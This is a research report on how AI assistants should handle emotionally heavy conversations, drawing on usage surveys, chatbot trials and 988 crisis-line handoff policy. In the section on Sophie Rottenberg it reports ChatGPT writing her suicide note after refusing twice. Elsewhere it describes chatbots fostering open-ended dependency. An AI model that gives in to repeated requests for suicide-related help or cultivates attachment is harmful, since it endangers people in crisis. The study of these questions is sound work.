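# When an AI assistant should hand off, limit or end emotionally heavy conversations

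## What the question is, and three cases to test the answers on

People mostly use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for practical things like drafting a letter or checking a fact, but some also talk to them about a divorce, a death in the family, loneliness or a wish to die. An *emotionally heavy conversation* is one in which a person discloses or works through strong distress. The companies that build assistants have to decide whether the assistant should keep talking in such a conversation, bring in a human, restrict the contact, or stop.

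Human listeners seldom need a general policy on when to limit or end a conversation, because circumstances mostly decide for them. A friend has to sleep, and a therapist has another client at four o'clock. Crisis lines answer all night, but each counsellor's shift ends and other callers are waiting. An assistant has none of these limits. Its five-hundredth reply arrives as fast as the first and shows no impatience, and the same service is available the next night. Developers do cap the number of messages, mainly on free plans, but they do it to ration computing power, and the cap can cut someone off when they are most distressed. If a conversation stops for any reason other than the person leaving, it is usually because someone at the company chose a rule in advance.

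Scientific American lists constant availability and seeming empathy among the features that can lead teenagers to a chatbot instead of a human. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, and later died. Her case shows that a chat log can be the only place where the warning signs appear, but it can't show how common such secrecy is or whether a different reply would have changed anything.

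### How many people bring distress to a chatbot

Surveys find that a fairly large share of people use chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of US teenagers had done so. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites two surveys of adults. In a Pew survey, 14% of US adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. In a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, around a third of respondents had used them for emotional support in the past year. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the higher UK figure doesn't necessarily mean that British adults use chatbots for support twice as much as Americans.

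Counting conversations instead of people gives a much smaller figure. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships, feelings and personal reflections. The two kinds of figure can both be true if many people have these conversations occasionally, among many others on different topics.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most important estimate for the hard cases. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) puts the number at about 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave the same share for users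 with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the shares would count some people more than once.

The user base has since grown to 1.2 billion a week, according to OpenAI, which would mean 1.8 million people a week if the 0.15% share still held. It may no longer hold, because it is more than a year old and the models have changed. OpenAI's later post on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives no new share. The user count is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that, by OpenAI's own account, people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

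The 0.15% figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and explains that rare events are hard to count because a detector that catches a useful fraction of the real cases will also produce false positives. If the detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the users who were in no danger, those errors alone would come to about 0.1% of all users, or two thirds of the reported figure, unless OpenAI corrected for them. It does not explain whether it did. In the other direction, the figure leaves out everyone who hinted at suicide without being explicit, and everyone who wished to be dead but had no plan or intention.

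Even if the true share is only a third of the estimate, that is still about 600,000 users a week at the current size. No company has enough staff to read that many users' conversations as they happen. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it has to review. So whatever the rule is, software will apply it nearly all the time.

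### Four things an assistant can do

The assistant can **stay**, which means continuing the conversation about the distress. 404 Media quotes a 2025 chat in which a man told ChatGPT that he was still in love with the wohe had just broken up with. ChatGPT offered to hold his confusion with him "for as long as you want". This is the purest form of staying, because the offer has no time limit and involves nobody else. The man's suicide later became the subject of a lawsuit against OpenAI. Staying can also be much more like first aid, as when the assistant guides a panicking person through a breathing exercise.

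The assistant can **hand off**, which means trying to bring in a human. The weakest version is a *referral*, in which the assistant gives the person a phone number or an address and leaves them to make contact. In a *warm handoff*, the first helper stays until the next one knows the situation and has taken over. *Escalation* brings in a human reviewer, a relative or an emergency service, with or without the person's consent. ChatGPT's mode for teenagers has an escalation feature, an alert to parents after a dangerous chat. A handoff only works if it reaches someone. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that no alerts arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts. OpenAI objects that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most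 of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active.

It can **limit** the contact by restricting how long, how often or about what a person can talk to it, for example with a daily cap on minutes, while the service stays open to them. The mildest related measure is a break reminder, which the user can dismiss. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, cites OpenAI's figure that nearly half of teenage users paused or left within five minutes in chats where a reminder appeared. The figure comes without a comparison group, and some of these users would have left anyway.

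The assistant can also **end** the conversation, so that the person cannot continue it. Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in 2025 for rare cases of persistent abuse, though the user can still open a new chat. A *pause* stops replies temporarily, either for a set time or until a human lifts the block.

An assistant can combine handing off, limiting and ending a conversation. OpenAI has published a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply hands off by suggesting a mental health professional, a friend or a doctor and giving a crisis number, but it also continues the conversation by asking what feels most frightening right now. An assistant could also pair a nightly time limit with a nudge to call a friend, or include a crisis number in its closing message.

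The effect of a referral depends on what the assistant does alongside it. Giving a crisis number in the middle of a conversation adds a second source of help, but if the assistant then refuses to discuss the subject any further, the conversation has in effect ended for the person. If the person had come to depend on the assistant and got neither notice nor a workable alternative, this may amount to *abandonment*, the term for withdrawing help in that way.

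### Levels of suicidal thought, and what a crisis line is

Clinicians treat some mentions of death as more serious than others. *Passive suicidal ideation* is a wish to be dead, or not to wake up, without any thought of bringing it about. *Active suicidal ideation* means thoughts of killing oneself. *Intent* means some intention of acting on those thoughts, and having a plan is more serious still. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used clinical questionnaire, follows roughly this order. Its questions on ideation start with the wish to be dead, then cover general thoughts of suicide, thoughts about a method, intent, and a plan. People can move between these levels in either direction within hours, so an answer given one day is limited evidence of the person's state the next.

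Many people who *self-harm*, for example by cutting or burning themselves, do it to cope with a feeling and have no wish to die, but self-harm is associated with a higher risk of suicide later.

OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers the upper end of this range, planning and intent. An assistant will also encounter the lower levels, and "I wish I could just not exist for a while" may need a very different response from "I'm going to do it tonight".

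A crisis line lets people in acute distress talk to a trained counsellor straight away. In the United States, calling or texting 988 reaches the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which is free and open at all hours. Callers don't have to be suicidal. Other countries have their own lines, so an assistant that gives 988 to someone in Manchester has failed to hand them off.

### Three cases

The following three people are inventions, and each of them makes a different part of the problem difficult.

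Case A talks to an assistant for two hours every night about a breakup. Case A has no thoughts of suicide and is in no danger, but has stopped calling friends. OpenAI's figures for teenagers are a rough comparison, though Case A may well be older. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives the average in its title and adds that less than 2% of teens go on for more than three hours at a stretch. Two hours a night is at least eight times that average, but an alert set at three straight hours would never flag Case A. Case A may have stopped calling friends because the nightly chats took their place, or because the friends had grown tired of hearing about the breakup, in which case the assistant is filling a gap that was already there.

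In Case B, a user at the dangerous end of the clinical range says they intend to die. The assistant gives the number of the crisis line, which is the standard response, but the user declines it and asks to keep talking. People have various reasons for preferring a chatbot to a human at such a moment, some of them quite sensible.

In case C, a user insults and threatens the assistant in message after message, and sometimes hints at self-harm. The hints could be sincere, another way of getting a reaction, or both. A person in a very bad state can be vile to whoever is at hand, so the abuse doesn't show that the hints are insincere.

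### Why no single rule obviously suits all three

One possible rule is that an assistant should always stay as long as the person wants. This gives the person in Case B what they ask for, and keeps the conversation available to someone who might otherwise be alone. The person in Case A would talk for two more hours tonight and two more tomorrow, and nothing would prompt them to call a friend. The person in Case C could continue the abuse indefinitely. Whether that is bad depends on what one thinks it does to them, and on whether one thinks an AI system could have interests of its own.

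A rule of always handing off has different problems. Case B has already refused, and the assistant cannot make them call anyone. It could escalate without consent, but then Case B may never disclose such a thing again. Case A has no emergency for a crisis counsellor to deal with, and the natural people to hand them to are the friends they no longer call.

A fixed cap, such as one hour a night, looks reasonable for Case A, but in Case B it could end the conversation when doing so would be most harmful. A rule that ends the chat when the user is abusive wouldn't affect Cases A and B, but it would end Case C just after a hint of self-harm. Exempting anyone who mentions self-harm could prevent that, but abusive users who are in no danger would soon learn which words keep the chat open, and the rule would no longer stop much of the abuse it was meant to stop.

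Doing what the person asks won't distinguish the cases either, because the people in Case A and Case B both ask for more conversation. The worry about the person in Case A is that more conversation may no longer be good for them in the long term.

An assistant that sorted people by danger before choosing how to act would have to infer from text what the three descriptions above state as fact. We stipulated that Case A is in no danger, but a real user wouldn't open the chat by saying so, and the man in 404 Media's account was also talking about a breakup. Even clinicians with time to think disagree about conversations like these. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable, in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also describes risks that show up only across separate conversations, where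 a request looks harmless unless it is read alongside an earlier one. A remark that Case A made on the twelfth night could change how the fortieth night should be read, and an assistant that starts each chat afresh would have no access to it.

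## What constant availability and patience give, and what they risk

Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes the appeal of AI as a listener in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*: "It's always available, it's never tired, it's always patient." An assistant offers both *availability*, meaning it is open at any hour, and *patience*, meaning it never tires of the person, however often they return to the same subject. The two don't always go together. A crisis line mainly offers availability, while a therapist who listens to a client discuss the same divorce in hour-long sessions for a year mainly offers patience.

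The risks of constant availability and of patience would call for different remedies. A closing time might help if people are talking to an assistant at 3 a.m. when they should be asleep. But if the problem is that the assistant keeps giving the same comforting answer, even for the fortieth time, a closing time would only delay the next repetition until the following day.

### The argument in favour

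The argument for such a listener rests on three premises:

- P1: Distress often comes when other people are asleep or out of reach.
- P2: Human listeners tire, and people in distress know this and hold back.
- P3: Being heard relieves distress, even when the listener is software.

P1 supports availability, P2 supports patience, and neither is worth much without P3.

An assistant's constant availability does help, but less widely than it seems to. Sleep researchers have found that suicides are more frequent in the small hours than the number of people awake would predict. In absolute numbers, though, more happen by day, and many countries have a crisis line that answers at night. The added benefit is mostly for people who don't think their trouble is bad enough for a crisis line, or who have nobody to talk to at any hour. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana,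 2026) analysed about 5,400 posts from 11 Reddit forums, several of them for users of companion chatbots. One user worked odd hours, usually came home to no one, and had begun to look forward to getting home to chat. People who post on such forums aren't typical users, so the posts can show that this happens but not how often.

The first half of P2 is well supported. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, review research on compassion fatigue, in which the effort of empathising makes people less willing to do it. Some health workers hold back empathy to avoid burning out. Users' accounts also support the second half. Huang and colleagues quote a Reddit user who didn't want to burden friends, felt worse for keeping quiet, and turned to a chatbot. Interviews and surveys of companion users suggest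 that fear of being judged is a main reason for choosing AI.

People may overestimate that second danger. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Those who talked to a human found humans much less judgmental than they had expected, by about one standard deviation. They didn't find them more supportive than expected, and people who had asked for a human were somewhat disappointed by the support they got. So talking to a person would probably reduce some of the fear that leads people to choose a chatbot, but a stranger might not be much comfort.

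Raters in one study judged AI replies more compassionate, on average, than replies from trained crisis responders. Ovsyannikova and colleagues wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from humans. In their third experiment, the humans were five volunteers from a group of Toronto helplines, all trained to take crisis calls. The researchers showed 247 raters one AI reply and one human reply to each account. The AI replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, and the volunteers' replies averaged 3.47. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI reply 74% of the time, and those who did know preferred it 62%.

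This result is good evidence that GPT-4 could write a more compassionate-sounding paragraph than five helpline volunteers, but it is weak evidence about crisis support. The raters weren't in distress themselves, the volunteers normally work by phone, and each account got a single reply, so the study didn't test patience. The volunteers' replies also rated about the same as those of ordinary people whom the researchers had picked for writing warmly. Helpline training presumably teaches skills that a compassion rating doesn't measure, such as asking about a plan and working out how to keep the caller safe that night.

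In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked with the chatbot themselves rated it above the human stranger only if they had chosen the chatbot. Those who had wanted a human and got the chatbot found it no more empathic or enjoyable than others found the human, though they were somewhat more satisfied. The chatbot's replies scored equally on an automated rating of empathy in both groups, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. This weakens the case for availability in particular. Someone who turns to an assistant at 3 a.m. because their sister is asleep is getting their second choice, and may get less out of it than the average rating suggests.

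There is also some evidence that talking to an AI companion brings relief. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites research in which it eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), is more sceptical and argues that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. Both could be right, since a person can feel better for an evening without feeling known. P3 looks true over minutes and hours, and the longer trials can test whether it holds over weeks.

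### The argument against

The argument against constant availability starts from the same relief. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a person has an intrusive doubt, for example that they hit someone with the car without noticing. They become anxious and ask their partner, "Are you sure I didn't?" The partner says yes, and the anxiety drops within seconds. That drop rewards the asking, and the person never learns that the anxiety would have faded without an answer. No answer can make them completely certain, so the doubt comes back with a stronger urge to ask. Clinicians call this *reassurance-seeking* and treat it as a compulsion, like checking the stove. In the standard therapy, exposure and response prevention, the person faces the doubt and practises not asking. Therapists often coach relatives to stop answering.

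An assistant can make it easier to stay in this loop. A worn-out partner eventually snaps "you've asked me that already", which is unpleasant but ends the round. A patient assistant doesn't interrupt like this, and the person doesn't have to wait until someone is awake to ask. People without OCD may also get into this loop. For example, no answer can settle "Do you think my ex ever really loved me?", but a person can ask an assistant every night.

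*Co-rumination* is when two people repeatedly go over a problem's causes and the feelings around it without getting closer to doing anything. Studies of teenagers have linked it to closer friendships and also to more symptoms of depression and anxiety. For friends, the closeness is some compensation, and the conversation has natural stopping points because the other person has problems of their own to talk about. An assistant has no such problems to bring up, so the conversation can stay on the user's problem indefinitely.

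These two worries are extrapolations from what happens between people. The chatbot trials below measured outcomes such as loneliness, mood and attachment, and didn't measure either process directly. The worries also apply to a particular way of being patient rather than to patience in general. An assistant that remembers earlier chats could stay patient without feeding the loop in the same way, by kindly pointing out that this is the tenth time the question has come up and asking what the person hopes the next answer will do.

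The remaining worry is that the assistant replaces contact with other people. One Reddit user in Huang and colleagues' data had noticed how easy it was to rely on chatbots instead of reaching out to someone. Another expected to be alone again if the chatbot disappeared, which suggests it wasn't replacing anyone. Accounts like these can't show how often replacement happens, but several randomized trials provide relevant evidence.

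### What randomized trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). Loneliness fell slightly overall, and so did socializing with other people. But everyone used the chatbot, so either change could have come from the holidays or the season.

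Randomization lets the researchers compare the nine groups, and the differences between them were tiny. People assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than people who chose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4), but a little less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The more alarming result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. But this is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the extra time. Someone whose month was going badly may have chatted more because of it, and adjusting for loneliness on day one doesn't rule that out.

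Shi and colleagues went back to the same 981 people to see whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. In the group assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). Neither share changed much in the non-personal group. Because topics were assigned at random, this is decent evidence that talking to an assistant about personal matters makes people more inclined to do so again and somewhat less inclined to go to a human. However, the study measured only stated preferences, not whom people actually called, and most of the personal group would still have chosen a human.

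In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend its user. They made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1, by adding or subtracting a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity towards or away from a trait. The versions ranged from cold and formal to full of humour, simulated emotion and personal interest. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version and to either emotional topics or UK policy debates. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

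In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew instead. Over the month, people were about 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this sadness increased from week to week. Those versions also improved mood slightly more right after a chat, but this effect faded over the sessions, and by the end there was no detectable difference in emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

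Across the trial, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder to part from it. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that if 11 people discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot, one more of them would show this pattern than if the same 11 discussed politics with a cold version.

The effect of topic is harder to interpret. People who discussed emotional matters scored higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points to 10 over the month. But the reliance score includes acting on the chatbot's advice, and a conversation about one's sleep offers more to act on than one about UK policy. The emotional group also ended with slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had chatted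 only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off, though this comparison was not randomized. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats may keep people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, without harming them directly.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia tested whether a chatbot can stand in for a person. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Chatting with Sam eased negative mood more than journaling did, but only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than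 Talking to a Chatbot*.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return it when texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks that what's missing may be the chance to give support. If that's right, more patience won't fix it, because a listener that needs nothing gives the user nobody to care for. The comparison was imperfect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the paired students had met briefly in person and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. Students also live among potential friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, suggests that AI companions could be worth more to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

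By contrast, in a trial described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students at several universities who used an AI wellbeing tool became less lonely over a semester. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but less steeply. The students who used the tool also felt closer to their university. This result is compatible with the Sam result, since a tool built for wellbeing may push people towards others in a way that an open-ended supportive friend doesn't. It does show that talking to software doesn't necessarily make people lonelier.

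All these chatbots were equally tireless, so none of the trials tested patience itself. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing availability, by taking it away. The trial paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one, assigned at random, and used software to block more than thirty of them. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. If the groups were otherwise identical, about 54% of the two-week group would end up less lonely than the average person in the one-day group. With no effect, that would be 50%. The two-week group also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks later, although by then almost 30% of participants had dropped out. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change.

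Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and some participants said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. So the trial supports the idea that assistants displace some human contact, but that contact may have been small everyday requests for help. People who had had an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but daily minutes of AI use made no difference to the benefit, which is a problem for using them to measure risk.

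The evidence on heavy emotional use over a long period is only correlational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged at follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Because the researchers measured later engagement and time with people in the same survey, the results could mean that time with the chatbot replaced time with people, or that people who had lost touch with their friends turned to the chatbot.

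### A listener with no link to anyone else

We can't learn much about the worst outcomes from averages over healthy volunteers. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts and hid them from everyone close to her, though she had more human help nearby than most people. NPR reports that she had moved in with her parents, that her father is a psychologist who studies depression, and that she was seeing a therapist. She had used a prompt from Reddit to set ChatGPT up as a therapist called Harry. Her chat log was nearly 1,800 pages long and also covered recipes and job applications.

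When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a long list of steps, including calling 988 and seeing a therapist, though she already had one. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the situation called for exploring why she didn't want to tell the therapist or anyone else. An assistant with unlimited time is well placed to ask about that, and to gently ask again. ChatGPT was also patient without being firm. It refused twice to write her suicide note, then wrote it when she asked a third time.

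Laura Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships, and that her daughter might be alive. That is possible, but people hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), the writer recalls a suicide note they wrote decades ago, at 25, telling their parents that they had hidden their suicidal thoughts on purpose. Their parents never had reason to read it. Reiley describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of falling apart, and shame could have kept her silent with or without ChatGPT.

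Whoever is right about that, a friend who hears such a thing might keep the secret, but might also lie awake over it and ring her mother in the morning. ChatGPT's availability and patience made it easy for her to confide in it, but at the time it had no way to contact anyone she knew, including the people in the same house.

### What this means for Case A

The user in Case A talks about a breakup for two hours every night and has stopped calling friends. If the chats happen at eight in the evening, when friends are awake, the assistant's constant availability adds little. If they happen at two in the morning, availability matters more, but the user also loses sleep. Patience is probably the bigger draw at either hour, because few friends would listen to two hours a night on the same breakup for a sixth week.

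No trial here covers use close to Case A's two hours a day. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged under 28 minutes. The harm at two hours could be much worse than the small effects in the trials, or Case A could be someone who would be just as lonely without the assistant. The finding that applies best to Case A is the shift in preference after personal conversations, because it fits what has already happened with the friends.

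That is enough reason for the assistant to bring up the friends early, before the habit becomes fixed, and to suggest something specific, such as texting one of them to ask how they are. If Li is right about giving support, asking after a friend may help more than another hour of sympathy. The evidence does not justify locking Case A out. The one trial that cut people off involved paid volunteers who mostly used AI for practical tasks, and it lowered loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation. The content of the chats is probably a better guide than the two hours. If this week's chats are about whether to move flat and last week's were about who keeps the dog, Case A is making progress. If every night comes back to whether the ex ever loved them, the assistant should stop trying to answer that question and talk with Case A about why it keeps coming up.

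## How crisis services hand a person from one helper to another

The person in Case A can text a friend without anyone arranging it. Someone in more danger may need another person to make the connection, and clinics and crisis lines have several ways of doing this. These methods differ mainly in how long the first helper stays involved and whether the person in danger has agreed to the handoff.

### Five ways to pass someone on

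Suppose a man tells his doctor that he has been thinking about suicide. In a *referral*, the doctor gives him a counsellor's phone number and he has to ring it himself. *Social prescribing for suicide prevention*, a proposal for Australia, calls this signposting and argues that people at risk need more than contact details, because trust and isolation are often part of the problem. In a *cold transfer*, the doctor's office puts him through to the counsellor's line and hangs up. He doesn't have to dial, but the counsellor knows nothing about him, and if nobody picks up, the doctor won't find out.

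In a *warm handoff*, a doctor brings a counsellor into the room and stays until the counsellor has taken over. After any type of handoff, a helper can also make a *follow-up call* days or weeks later to ask how the person is and whether they got the help they were offered.

An *emergency dispatch* sends police, firefighters or an ambulance crew to a person in crisis. The 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a guide for the US crisis line's counsellors, treats a dispatch as voluntary if the person asked for it or freely agreed to it. Any other dispatch is involuntary, even when the person is medically unable to agree. So an ambulance for someone who has passed out after an overdose counts as involuntary, even though they never objected.

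### A warm handoff step by step

The doctor starts by asking for consent, and PBGH's *Warm hand-off scripts and procedures from primary care to behavioral health* (2024) suggests wording. In one script, the doctor says the specialist is right there and could see the patient next week, then asks if that's okay. In another, the doctor offers two appointments, one for medication and one for counselling, and promises to follow up in two weeks. A particular person and appointment are easier to accept than a general offer of help. The promise to follow up also shows the patient that accepting a counsellor doesn't mean losing the doctor.

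Next, the doctor briefs the counsellor. *Designing health information technology tools for behavioural health clinicians* reports that doctors explained the patient's history aloud in warm handoffs. When they sent a written referral instead, they didn't always enter a reason, and the clinician had to search the patient's chart for one. For a suicidal person, a useful briefing would cover what they have said about dying, whether they have a plan and the means, whether they have already done anything, who is with them, and what they have agreed to. The briefing also saves them from repeating the whole story to a stranger.

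The briefing is best done as a three-way conversation, so that the person can correct it. Crisis lines also use three-way calls when a worried relative rings about someone else. The 988 Lifeline guide suggests that the counsellor join a call with the relative and the person at risk, to talk to that person directly. If the person is in treatment but can't or won't tell their therapist about the danger, the counsellor can set up a call between the relative and the therapist. This might have helped Sophie Rottenberg, whose therapist didn't know about the danger, but it requires a relative or friend who knows about it.

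The first helper then confirms that the next one has taken over. After a crew is dispatched, a 988 counsellor can stay on the line until they hear it arrive, or phone the 911 centre, the emergency room or the person. If the crew never reached the person, the counsellor can ask a friend or the person's therapist to check on them. *Bridging the gap*, a study of a programme in which a crisis centre phoned patients after they left an emergency department, found that staff also wanted to know what happened to patients between the two services.

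The first helper leaves only after this. One clinician in *Formative evaluation prior to implementation of a brief treatment* said a warm handoff takes an extra 10 to 15 minutes and requires a free room, and saw this as a subtle disincentive. Most of the clinicians still supported warm handoffs.

### What 988 does when someone may be about to die

The 988 network consists of more than 200 independent centres, and each must have a written policy consistent with 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (June 2024, due for review in May 2026). The policy requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide, and the guide recommends doing so within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text chat. Counsellors ask whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Someone who has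 harmed themselves may need an ambulance more urgently than further conversation.

A person is at *imminent risk* if the counsellor believes that, without action, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon. Counsellors usually base this judgment on a stated desire and intention to die, plus the capability to carry it out. The person in Case B has stated an intention, so a counsellor would still need to ask how and when, and whether the means are within reach.

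If the risk is imminent, the counsellor first tries to build enough trust that the person takes part in keeping themselves safe. They then look together for the least invasive measure that would work. The person might give their pills to a neighbour, have a friend stay overnight, or agree to a *safety plan*, a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. In many places, a *mobile crisis team* of mental health workers can also come to the person.

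Under the policy, counsellors must send emergency services without the person's consent, but only as a last resort, when the person remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety or has already begun an attempt. A supervisor must be reachable at all hours and should ideally approve the decision beforehand. A supervisor must also review every dispatch, with or without consent, ideally within 72 hours, and consider whether something less invasive would have worked.

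An earlier version of the policy, which Draper and colleagues described in 2015, was partly a response to counsellors doing too little. In 33 calls that Mishara and colleagues monitored while a suicide attempt was in progress, counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in only six. But according to *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016), the policy also warned that involuntary rescues can be stigmatizing and traumatic and can deter people from seeking help again.

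Gould and colleagues studied how counsellors applied the policy in 2012, when the service had a different name and number. At eight centres, 132 counsellors filled in a form after each of 491 calls from people they considered to be at imminent risk.

| Outcome of the imminent-risk call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Risk fell enough that emergency services weren't needed | 192 | 39.1% |
| Counsellor sent emergency services with the caller's agreement | 94 | 19.1% |
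| Counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration | 121 | 24.6% |
| Risk did not clearly fall enough, but no emergency services were sent | 86 | 17.5% |

Two calls appear in both emergency rows. Most callers in the last row agreed to something less invasive, and 26 of them agreed to go to hospital by themselves or with someone they knew. Counsellors got the caller to collaborate in some way on 76.4% of all 491 calls. Callers most commonly agreed to do something themselves to reduce the risk, such as working on a safety plan.

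Counsellors made some intervention without the caller's collaboration on 18.2% of calls when the caller was well engaged, compared with 53.7% when engagement was low. This fits the idea that building trust avoids the need for force, but callers in the greatest danger may also be the hardest to engage. Volunteers intervened without collaboration on 42.7% of their calls, and paid staff on 23.7%. The researchers allowed for differences between centres, but the gap could still come from which calls volunteers got or from their having less practice.

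The counsellors judged both the risk and the outcome themselves, and the study didn't track whether callers survived. It therefore shows what counsellors do but not whether the dispatches saved lives.

Newer figures from a much larger set of calls are similar. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) used reports from 988 Lifeline centres for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Among centres that reported on imminent risk, counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0% of nearly two million calls, and involuntary dispatches made up about 0.8% of all calls. But 25.3% of imminent-risk calls led to a voluntary dispatch and 24.8% to an involuntary one. These two shares are rough, because centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately.

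988's public website uses the "less than two percent" figure to show how rarely emergency services get involved. The figure is fair for the average caller, who isn't at imminent risk. For someone like Case B, who is deciding whether to tell a counsellor about a plan, the chance of an unwanted visit may be closer to one in four.

### How well referrals, follow-up calls and warm handoffs work

Few people take up a plain referral to somewhere new. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 376 suicidal callers about two weeks after their call. Of those referred to a mental health service they hadn't used before, 14.3% had followed through, compared with 68.1% of those referred back to a current or former provider. Two weeks isn't long to get a first appointment, though, and some callers found help elsewhere. About half of the suicidal callers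 with a mental health referral used some mental health service. More than half of the callers who used none thought the problem would pass or that they could handle it themselves. Among suicidal callers, 41.2% mentioned money or insurance, and a friendlier introduction wouldn't fix that.

Follow-up calls are meant to help people after the first conversation ends. In an early study of crisis callers, 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again in the following weeks. Gould and colleagues (2018) later evaluated a programme in which 41 counsellors at six centres made follow-up calls to 550 people. SPRC's *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* (2017) reports that 79.6% of those interviewed said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said they had kept them safe. People who got more calls were more likely to report a benefit.

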